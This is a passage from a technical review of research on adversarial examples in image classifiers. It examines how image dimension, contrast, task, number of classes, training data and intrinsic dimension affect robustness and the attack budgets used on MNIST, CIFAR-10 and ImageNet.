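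In the CIFAR-10 experiment, gradients grew with image size only on test images. On training images, they shrank during training and ended up the same at every size, even without adversarial training. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was robust on most training images but on fewer than half the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their untrained behaviour away from the training images.

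They blame the classifier rather than the images, since a sharper picture should make an object easier to recognise. However, their main experiments used very small attack budgets, 0.2/255 and 1.3/255, where a linear approximation of the loss works well. The $\sqrt{n}$ rule may be less accurate at usual budgets such as 8/255, because the loss is less linear there. This is also why PGD takes several steps.

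### Concentration of measure

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, look for limits that apply to every possible classifier. They treat an image as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1. Their argument relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

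For example, suppose a classifier sorts images of uniform random noise by whether their average brightness is above or below mid-grey. The signed ℓ2 distance from an image to the boundary between the two classes has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, whatever the image size, so about 95% of the images lie within 0.57 of the boundary. An attacker can cover a distance of 0.57 by changing every value by about 5/255 at MNIST's size, but only 0.4/255 at ImageNet's.

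The general proof runs as follows:

1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube. With more than two classes, at most one class can have more than half.
2. The rest of the cube, where the classifier gives other labels, fills at least half the space. A theorem from geometry limits how much of the cube can lie further than ε from such a set. In ℓ2, that share is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$.
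3. An image is safe only if it lies in this remote part.
4. Let $U$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. The probability that an image of the class is safe is at most $U$ times the volume of the remote part.

A random image of the class is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

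$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The printed theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent instead of $\pi$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects this misprint from the original proof.

The ℓ2 bound doesn't contain $n$. If $U$ is 1, at least 99.3% of images are vulnerable at a budget of 1, whether they have 784 values or 150,528. Dimension matters because a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length is a smaller change per value in a larger image. In terms of the mean squared error $\gamma = \varepsilon^2/n$, the exponential is $e^{-\pi n\gamma}$, which shrinks rapidly as $n$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed. If $U$ stays bounded, almost every image has an adversarial example at any fixed $\gamma > 0$ once $n$ is large enough.

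The bound has the same form in ℓ∞ but is much weaker, because ε can't usefully exceed 1. Even with $U$ equal to 1, a budget of 0.3 gives a guarantee of only 60%, and 8/255 gives none because the formula is negative. Shafahi and colleagues point out that this weakness is inherent in the cube. If a classifier only checks whether one particular pixel is dark or bright, an ℓ∞ attacker can change its answer only when that pixel is within ε of mid-grey, however many other pixels the image has. They also give a tighter bound for classes that fill a tiny part of the cube, which can help on ImageNet because at least one of its 1,000 classes must fill no more than a thousandth of the space.

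Real classes are far from evenly spread, and this can make $U$ enormous. If each of MNIST's 784 values stayed within half its range, the class would fill at most $2^{-784}$ of the cube, and $U$ would be at least $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. The bound would then guarantee nothing for ℓ2 budgets below about 13, and the usual budget is 2.0. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that classes with exponentially large densities can escape their result. The bound's usefulness for larger images therefore depends on whether $U$ grows fast enough with image size to cancel the exponential.

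### Enlarging MNIST

To increase dimension without changing image content, Shafahi and colleagues made a "big MNIST" by replacing every pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. Enlarging a perturbation in the same way multiplies its ℓ2 norm by $b$ and leaves its ℓ∞ norm unchanged.

They prove that the best achievable robustness changes only by this factor, $b$. If every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable on a certain share of images at an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least that share at $b\varepsilon$, and the reverse also holds.

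Enlarging the digits can't make the problem harder, because a robust classifier for small images can also handle enlarged ones if a first step replaces each $b \times b$ block with its average. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so this step shrinks a perturbation of ℓ2 length $b\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon$. The combined classifier is therefore at least as robust at $b\varepsilon$ as the original was at $\varepsilon$. In ℓ∞, the average change in a block can't exceed its largest change, so a classifier that resists 0.3 on small digits also resists 0.3 on enlarged digits once the averaging step is added.

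Ordinary training doesn't produce such classifiers. Without adversarial training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to attack than networks for the originals. With adversarial training, the curve of vulnerability against ℓ2 budget was twice as wide at 56×56 as at 28×28, and twice as wide again at 112×112, as the theorem predicts. This agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. They also found that average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages, made CIFAR-10 networks more robust at almost the same accuracy, although the improvement was smaller than their theory predicted.

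Shafahi and colleagues then compared adversarially trained networks on two ten-class datasets of nearly equal dimension, MNIST enlarged to 56×56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 network was much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images, more than their dimension, explains why adversarial training works better on some datasets than on others. In their account, neighbouring MNIST pixels are so strongly correlated that each class is packed into a small part of the cube, while CIFAR-10's classes are more spread out, which lowers $U$ and makes the bound stronger.

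The comparison is good evidence against dimension as the main cause, because CIFAR-10 had slightly fewer values and still did much worse. It is weaker evidence that $U$ is the cause, because Shafahi and colleagues didn't measure $U$ on either dataset, and the datasets also differ in contrast, in how hard the images are to classify without an attack, and in other ways. Shafahi and colleagues also suspect that their adversarially trained MNIST networks were close to the best achievable robustness. But they used the PGD attack, which badly overstated the ℓ2 robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, so a stronger attack could change these curves.

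### How much of the cube a class fills

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure how tightly image classes are packed. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each class they calculated the volume of a box around all its images, lined up with the directions in which the images vary most. They then computed

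$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{n}$$

so that the volume equals $e^{-\lambda n}$. If λ stays positive as the images grow, the volume shrinks exponentially with dimension.

λ itself increased with resolution. Its average over the VegSeed classes rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, which means the typical side of the box fell from 45% of the pixel range to 5%. The average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. Each dataset as a whole also filled less of the cube as resolution increased, but its classes shrank faster.

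A class that fits inside such a box must somewhere have a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$. With this value for $U$, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues becomes

$$1 - \frac{e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

In high dimensions, this can be a useful guarantee only if γ is greater than about λ/π. For VegSeed at 32×32, that means a mean squared error of about 0.25, or a typical change of half the pixel range to each value. An attacker allowed changes that large could turn any image grey. The attacks in the study succeeded with mean squared errors mostly between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. The theorem is true, but it gives no reason to expect adversarial examples at such small distances.

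It is less certain that λ grows with resolution than that it is large. A box in $n$ dimensions has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and the researchers had only 300 originals for each VegSeed class, so they added flipped, rotated, cropped, filtered and compressed copies. At 96×96, they had at least 30,000 images per class for 27,648 dimensions. The box is then likely to be too thin in many directions, which would raise λ. At 32×32, they had about ten images per dimension, so the λ of 0.80 is probably more reliable. That value is already large enough to make the bound useless at normal budgets.

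Tight packing doesn't mean that a robust classifier exists either. Pal and colleagues had proved that robustness requires at least one class to be packed this tightly, but the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that second condition generally impossible to check on real images.

### The same images at four sizes

Since the theory was inconclusive, they measured the effect of resolution directly. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the scenes were the same at every size. They tested four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They tested each kind with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input and with AI-based denoising. Across four sizes and three datasets, that made 192 trained networks.

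The attack was a version of PGD with no effective limit on the perturbation. It took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped as soon as the label changed, which gives an estimate of each image's minimum adversarial distance. The main result for each network is the mean squared error at which 90% of the images it initially classified correctly were misclassified. The table shows this error, in millionths, for the most robust network at each size, with the corresponding ℓ2 length, $\sqrt{n \times \text{MSE}}$.

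| Pixels a side | n | VegSeed MSE | VegSeed ℓ2 | Food-30 MSE | Food-30 ℓ2 | ResynthDB MSE | ResynthDB ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 667 | 2.9 | 316 | 2.0 | 71.1 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 100 | 2.2 | 149 | 2.7 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 73.6 | 3.8 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 56.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared error of the perturbation fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension grows. But on all three datasets, the required perturbation had a greater ℓ2 length at 400 pixels than at 64. On VegSeed it rose from 2.9 to 4.6, with a dip at 128 pixels. Someone who set the same ℓ2 budget at every size would conclude that the largest images were the hardest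 to attack.

If the gradient argument held exactly, the ℓ2 length would stay constant and the mean squared error would fall by a factor of 39, in proportion to $1/n$. If the networks were as robust on large images as the enlarged-MNIST theorem allows for repeated pixels, the mean squared error would stay constant and the ℓ2 length would rise by a factor of 6.25. The most robust networks fell between these two cases on all three datasets.

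On ResynthDB, many of the weaker networks did worse than the gradient argument predicts. For the undefended ResNet-50, the mean squared error fell by a factor of 132, so the ℓ2 length fell too, from 0.29 to 0.16. In seven of the 16 combinations of network and defence, all using ResNet-50 or MobileNet, large ResynthDB images were clearly easier to attack by both measures. On Food-30, by contrast, attacking each of the 16 combinations took a longer ℓ2 perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64. The researchers suggest that resolution matters more when a task depends on weak cues. An image generator's traces may be mostly in fine detail, which a faint perturbation could easily disguise.

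Factors other than resolution also changed with image size. Three of the four kinds of network were pretrained on ImageNet, so 64×64 images probably differed more from their pretraining data than larger images did. On VegSeed, the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes, which may explain the sudden drop between 64 and 128.

Adversarial training also used the same attack settings at all image sizes, with 200 steps of 0.01. If 0.01 is the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual in an ℓ2 attack, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 4.6/255 at 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400. The networks for large images may therefore have trained against much fainter attacks, which would lower the mean squared error they could withstand. This can't be the whole explanation,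 since undefended networks also withstood less mean squared error at larger sizes.

Networks generally classified the larger images more accurately without an attack, so at very small budgets robust accuracy could be higher on them even though they were easier to attack. Measures that include only images classified correctly before the attack, such as the one in the table, don't reflect this difference in initial accuracy.

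The study also covers targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong label. They must therefore reach that class's region, which may be a small part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the concentration argument to this case and find that targeting a class adds an ℓ2 distance of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V)/\pi}$, where $V$ is the smallest share of the cube that the classifier gives to any class. For a share of one in a thousand, that is 1.5 at any image size. The proof also relies on $U$ being small, so it has the same weakness on real images.

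At 64 pixels, targeted attacks on the most robust VegSeed network needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared error of untargeted attacks. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.3. On Food-30 it fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 at first but ended at 3.9.

### Attacks on part of an image

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept the images and networks the same and varied how many dimensions the attacker could use. They ran PGD against a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For each image, they randomly chose $d$ of its $n$ values and let the attack change only those.

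A larger budget could make up for having fewer values to change. In ℓ∞, the attack success rate depended almost entirely on $\varepsilon \times d/n$, so an attacker with a tenth of the values needed ten times the budget. In ℓ2, it depended on $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, so the same attacker needed only about three times the budget. When success rate was plotted against these quantities, the curves for different $d$ nearly coincided on all three datasets.

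A linear classifier behaves in the same way. If its score is $w \cdot x + b$, an ℓ∞ attacker can change the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs it can alter. A random tenth of the weights contributes on average a tenth of that sum. For an ℓ2 attacker, the change depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights, so a random tenth of the weights still gives about a third of the full effect. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) proves a similar result for any gradient. A random $k$-dimensional subspace typically captures about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the gradient's length, where $n$ is the input dimension. The rule holds only partly in ℓ1, because the change can depend on a single large weight that a random selection may miss.

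Godfrey and colleagues report that attack success fell significantly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the input values. Restricting the attacker to a tenth of the values raises the required budget tenfold, but attacks can still succeed because undefended networks fail at budgets far below the usual ones. On ImageNet, changing a tenth of the values by 8/255 has the same effect as changing all of them by 0.8/255, which is often enough to fool an undefended ResNet-50. A robust network would probably benefit even from looser limits on the attacker's access.

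Godfrey and colleagues suggest that attacking $d$ dimensions of a large image is effectively the same as attacking a $d$-dimensional image. That seems wrong for comparing datasets, because the network's weights in their experiments stayed the same when the attacker lost access to part of the image. A network built for smaller images would start with larger weights, which partly make up for having fewer inputs. If their ℓ∞ rule applied to whole datasets, ImageNet's budget would have to be 49 times smaller than CIFAR-10's, as Goodfellow's original argument implies, instead of seven times smaller.

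Their results fit the gradient argument well, since both follow from networks being roughly linear over short distances. It is less clear how the results relate to the concentration bound, which for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ depends only on the budget, not on the number of dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues don't call this a contradiction, because Shafahi and colleagues derived a guaranteed minimum for all classifiers, not an estimate for a particular one.

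The CLIP networks in the resolution study are a practical case of limited access. CLIP resizes every image to 224×224, so an attacker who can change only a 64×64 image controls about 8% of the dimensions that reach the network. If those dimensions were random, then by the ℓ2 rule the attack would need roughly 12 times the mean squared error needed with direct access to the resized image. For the undefended CLIP network on Food-30, the mean squared error at 64 pixels was only 3.6 times that at 256. Coarse patterns are probably more effective than random ones against such a network. Godfrey and colleagues note that an attacker who chooses the dimensions carefully can probably do better than their random selections.

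### Extra pixels and extra detail

The studies agree that ordinary training leaves networks more sensitive to a given change per input value when images are larger, but they disagree about whether robust networks must have the same problem. Shafahi and colleagues proved that they need not when images are enlarged by repeating pixels, and adversarial training came close to this result on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

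Studies conflict on how resolution affects robustness when larger images contain real detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training worked best at full resolution on their 12 ImageNet classes. In the 2026 study, nearly all adversarially trained networks withstood smaller changes per pixel value as resolution rose. Both studies measure attacks by the change to each pixel value, so the choice of unit can't explain the conflict.

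The training budgets may explain why the two studies' results differ. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained at a range of budgets and compared whole curves of accuracy against vulnerability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used one set of attack settings, and their networks for larger images tended to be more accurate without an attack, so some of the lost robustness may reflect a trade-off with accuracy. The two studies also tested very different perturbations, one using a tiny fixed budget and the other the distance at which 90% of images are misclassified. Training on the same photographs at several resolutions, with several per-value budgets at each resolution, would show which explanation is right. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether geometry, the images or network design causes the effect they measured.

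Their measurements still give a rough idea of how much of the difference in budgets image size could explain. When images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, $n$ rose 39-fold, and the RMS perturbation that the most robust networks could withstand fell by a factor of 2.4 on Food-30, 3.9 on VegSeed and 4.8 on ResynthDB. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, $n$ rises 49-fold and the ℓ∞ budget halves. A reduction like that is therefore plausible if the aim is to make the tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet about equally hard, although the two datasets differ in much more than image size.

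Image size can account for only a small part of the gap between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets. The ℓ∞ budget falls almost tenfold from MNIST to CIFAR-10, while $n$ grows fourfold. When image width increased from 64 to 128 pixels, $n$ also grew fourfold, and the RMS perturbation fell by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.6.

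## Contrast, image content, number of classes and training data

Image size doesn't explain most of the gap between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets. The datasets also differ in contrast, since nearly every pixel of an MNIST digit is black or white, while a photograph uses the whole range of shades. Photographs also vary more in content, and networks seem to need more photographs than digits to become robust. Several researchers have changed one such property at a time and retrained their networks on the altered images.

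### Black, white and grey

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, edited the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to make the two datasets more alike, while keeping every image recognisable. They smoothed MNIST by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping whichever was larger, the average or the original value. This adds grey around the strokes. They made CIFAR-10 more like black and white by applying a saturation formula to every value $x$:

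$$\hat x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)}{2}\,|2x-1|^{2/p}$$

A saturation level $p$ of 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level leaves only those two values. Levels below 2 pull pixel values towards mid-grey.

For each version of a dataset, they trained one network normally and one adversarially, then tested both on that version. Within each dataset, the labels, image size, network design and attack stayed the same. The table shows accuracy for some of the versions, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

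| Version | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 3×3 pixels | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8×8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
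| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, black and white only | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

On MNIST, the edits changed ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point but robust accuracy by 15 points. On CIFAR-10, a saturation level of 8 lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by less than two points and raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 78.1%.

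Thresholding probably explains most of this. A network can treat everything below 0.5 as black and everything above it as white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at most, so thresholding restores a black-and-white image exactly. But the attacker can move a grey pixel of 0.4 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Smoothing MNIST images creates more of these grey pixels.

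The arithmetic also fits CIFAR-10. Its pixels take 256 values, and a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker push the 16 values closest to mid-grey across the threshold. At a saturation level of 4, the attacker can push only the closest two across. At level 8, the attacker can push none across, because the formula leaves no values between 0.375 and 0.625. Robust accuracy nearly stops rising around that level.

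Thresholding removes the intermediate shades, which matter much more for classifying photographs than digits. Removing all of them lowered accuracy without an attack by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by almost 15 points on CIFAR-10. At saturation levels of 4 and above, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks all had an accuracy of about 80% without an attack, about the same as an ordinary network gets from black-and-white images. They had apparently learned to ignore the shades, even at levels where an ordinary network could still use them to reach 93%.

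These scores depend on PGD finding the errors, but Ding and colleagues also used a training method that guarantees a limit on the error under any attack within 0.3. That limit was also lower on black-and-white MNIST, at 3.00% compared with 37.70% on the original digits.

They tested two other explanations. One is that an attacker has less room on a black-and-white image, since black can't get darker and white can't get lighter. To test this, they let PGD leave the valid pixel range. Accuracy on black-and-white MNIST fell from 98.1% to 96.1%, but no other version lost more than 0.3 percentage points, so the missing room explains little.

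The second explanation was that more extreme pixel values move the classes further apart. To test it, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits until the average distance between neighbouring images of different classes matched that of smoothed digits. At one such distance, robust accuracy was 89.6% on the smoothed digits, 94.9% on the faded originals and 98.5% on the faded black-and-white digits. The faded black-and-white digits had pixel values of about 0.1 and 0.9, still far enough apart for thresholding to work at a budget of 0.3.

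Even a change in exposure can affect robustness. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 varied widely. Two sets of photographs of the same objects could therefore give different robust accuracies because of differences in camera settings or preprocessing.

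### Contrast and image size

*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) varied contrast and image size on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The attacks used ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. None of the networks was adversarially trained. Some had no defence, and others received images cleaned by JPEG compression or total variance minimisation (TVM), which smooths out small variations.

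The contrast tests used separate networks trained on images with half, normal and double contrast. On MNIST, the three networks had nearly equal accuracy without an attack, between 97.97% and 98.44%. With an attack budget of 2/255, the half-contrast network was about 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others. At 16/255 under the one-step FGSM attack, the gap grew to 33 points. Higher contrast mostly helped on the CIFAR datasets too, although doubling it sometimes reduced accuracy at 16/255.

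Much of the effect of contrast comes from measuring the budget in absolute pixel values. Halving the contrast halves every difference between pixels but leaves the budget unchanged. A network could double the contrast again in its first layer, but this would also double the perturbation. An attack of 8/255 on the half-contrast images is therefore roughly as severe as one of 16/255 on the originals.

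Overall contrast can't explain much of the difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 budgets, because the two datasets have similar pixel standard deviations. The shape of MNIST's pixel distribution, with nearly all values at or near black or white, seems to matter much more than its spread.

Image size had less consistent effects. Undefended networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were usually hardest to attack when the images were 14×14. On CIFAR-100, networks for the original 32×32 images were harder to attack than those for 16×16 or 64×64 versions. Pan and Zufelt suggest that the smallest images had lost details the network needed, while the largest gave the attacker more pixels to change. On ImageNet, the accuracy of undefended networks under attack was between 0% and 3.1%, too low to compare image sizes.

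Compression with JPEG or TVM often reversed the order. Larger images usually did better at small budgets, because small images have less detail to spare. On 14×14 MNIST digits, TVM did more damage than the attack itself at budgets up to 8/255. At 16/255, the order often switched back, with 14×14 images ahead of 56×56. On ImageNet, the 224×224 images had the highest accuracy at every budget with TVM, but did very badly with JPEG at 8/255 and 16/255.

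These reversals are better evidence about the defences than about the datasets. The attacks appear to have targeted the network without its compression step, and an attacker who knew about that step could allow for it. Both defences restored most of the accuracy against DeepFool whatever the budget, probably because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves only a faint perturbation to remove.

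Another problem with the CIFAR-10 size test is that its networks differed in training as well as image size. Pan and Zufelt couldn't get more than 65% accuracy by training a network from scratch on the resized images, so they started from the weights of the 32×32 network.

### The same images with two tasks

MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks differ in both the images they are trained on and the task they perform. To separate these two factors, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each digit with a photograph at equal weight. They trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object in the photograph. All images were 32×32 in colour, both tasks had ten classes, and matching networks started from the same random weights.

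They attacked ordinarily trained networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and summarised each robustness curve in one number:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\, f(0)}\int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $f(\varepsilon)$ is accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$. A network that loses no accuracy has an $R$ of 1. Dividing by $f(0)$ keeps a network from scoring higher just because it was more accurate without an attack. The table shows averages over 20 fully trained networks of each kind.

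| Images | Task | R, ResNet-50 | R, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blends | Digits | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Blends | Objects | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Digit recognition was far more robust than object recognition on the same blended images. Both tasks were less robust on the blends than on the original images, so the images also seemed to matter. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that task and image distribution each affect robustness.

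Blending halves the contrast of both the digit and the photograph, which weakens the evidence for the second part. If halving the contrast makes an attack twice as severe, $R$ should fall to half its original value or a little more. For digits, $R$ should then be at least 0.29 for the ResNet-50 and 0.16 for the fully connected network, which almost exactly matches the measured values. The results for objects fit as well. Lower contrast, rather than the clutter that the second image adds, could therefore explain nearly the whole drop.

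Contrast may also explain part of the effect of task. A digit in a blend is still a bold, bright shape, while an object consists of subtler differences in shade and colour. The task determines which signal the network has to use, and a perturbation of a given size can hide the weaker signal more easily.

FGSM is also a weak attack. An iterative attack would probably bring all four scores much closer to zero and might change the ratios between them.

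### Number of classes

With more classes, each image has more decision boundaries around it, and an attacker only has to cross the nearest one. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) tested this on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They trained networks on the first few classes of each dataset, then added more classes one at a time. They measured robustness as the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after an attack, so a drop in ordinary accuracy couldn't directly lower the score.

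Robustness generally fell as the number of classes rose, although the curves were noisy. Image size stayed the same throughout, and all the networks had ordinary training. But each added class also brought more training images, and some classes are harder to tell apart than others. Adding cats to a set that already contains dogs probably makes more difference than adding ships. Repeating the experiment with the classes added in several random orders would help separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of which classes were chosen.

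Sun and colleagues also resized the images. Robustness rose with image size at first and then fell, as in Pan and Zufelt's CIFAR-100 results. Sun and colleagues attribute the low robustness at the smallest sizes to overfitting, since ordinary accuracy dropped there too. The smallest images didn't show this extra weakness under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an ℓ2 attack that searches for small perturbations instead of climbing the training loss.

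### Training data

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that training a robust model can take far more examples than training an accurate one. According to Ding and colleagues, they also showed in theory that the number of examples needed differs greatly between data with binary values and data with normally distributed values.

For example, suppose each image has 10,000 values. In one class, every value is 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. In the other, every value is −1 plus the same kind of noise. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the training images from the second class, averages all the training images at each position, and uses the averages as weights. It then labels a new image by the sign of the weighted sum of its values.

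One training image is enough for more than 99.9% accuracy, because each of the 10,000 values carries a little information about the class and the classifier combines them. But most of each weight is noise from that one image. Larger weights make an attack more damaging, even when the extra size is noise, so an attacker who can change every value by 0.3 lowers accuracy to about 20%. With 100 training images, the noise largely averages out and the same attack has almost no effect.

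If every pixel were either 1 or −1, a change of 0.3 would never alter its sign. The classifier could restore every image by thresholding each pixel at zero, and robust learning would take no more data than ordinary learning. MNIST is close to this case, while CIFAR-10 has continuous shades and is more like the case with noisy values.

Ding and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained models on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full datasets. Robust accuracy on test images levelled off by 27,000 training images for the MNIST versions but was still rising at the full dataset size for the CIFAR-10 versions.

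Larger networks didn't make up for the shortage of training data. Making the CIFAR-10 network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on training images from 50.4% to 90.3%, but on test images it fell slightly, from 45.5% to 43.2%.

Saturation narrowed this gap with no extra images. At level 8, the wide network had 99.8% robust accuracy on training images and 78.1% on test images. Its accuracy on unattacked test images was 80.4%, so almost all of the remaining gap was ordinary generalisation error. Near-binary pixels evidently reduce the data needed for robustness. But they don't remove every difference between the datasets, because black-and-white CIFAR-10 kept benefiting from more data after black-and-white MNIST had levelled off.

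Sun and colleagues trained networks, without adversarial training, on growing subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, then went beyond the full datasets by adding images from a generative model. As the training set grew, robustness first fell and then rose, in some tests to nearly 100%. It began to rise earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10.

The fall in robustness may reflect increasingly intricate class boundaries, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but the rise may not be real. As the training sets grew, the networks became extremely confident and their gradients shrank towards zero, which are typical conditions for gradient masking. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness is real because they used no special defence, but ordinary training can also produce masking.

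In another experiment, they made the networks wider. The gradients shrank again and the networks looked more robust to FGSM and PGD, but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, so they concluded that the robustness wasn't real. In the data experiment, robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack eventually rose, though later than for the other attacks, so gradient masking may not explain all of the improvement.

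### Intrinsic dimension

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but most combinations of that many values look like noise. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its images vary. Researchers estimate it from the distances between images. If the images lay along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them would capture about twice as many neighbours. It would capture about four times as many on a plane, and about $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions.

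The maximum-likelihood estimator turns this into a formula. If $T_j(x_i)$ is the distance from image $x_i$ to its $j$th nearest neighbour, and the dataset has $N$ images, then

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{N(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x_i)}{T_j(x_i)}\right]^{-1}$$

When the $k$ nearest neighbours are all at about the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high. A simpler method, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours. Local PCA counts the main directions in which an image's neighbours vary.

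Whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 has the higher intrinsic dimension depends on the estimation method. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports 13 for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10 by maximum likelihood, and 15 and 32 by TwoNN, but 38 and 9 by local PCA. All six estimates are far below the number of values in an image.

Haldar and colleagues study how this difference affects a network. Training images hardly vary in most directions, so a network's sensitivity in those directions barely affects its answers during training. This sensitivity acts like a constant added to the score, and ordinary training doesn't remove it. An attacker can change the score by moving the image in one of those directions. In their MNIST example, faint changes to the background change the network's answer from 5 to 3, although a person still sees a 5.

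They prove a version of this for two-layer networks that have finished ordinary training on data in well-separated clusters. As the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension grows, the perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks, and its ℓ∞ size tends to zero. Extra resolution that adds no useful detail therefore makes such networks more vulnerable. This agrees with the experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, in which adversarial training removed the effect.

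The gap between input dimension and the data's intrinsic dimension explains little about why attack budgets differ between datasets beyond what input dimension already explains. Depending on the estimator, the gap is 746 to 771 of MNIST's 784 dimensions and 3,040 to 3,063 of CIFAR-10's 3,072. It therefore ranks the datasets in the same order as image size does.

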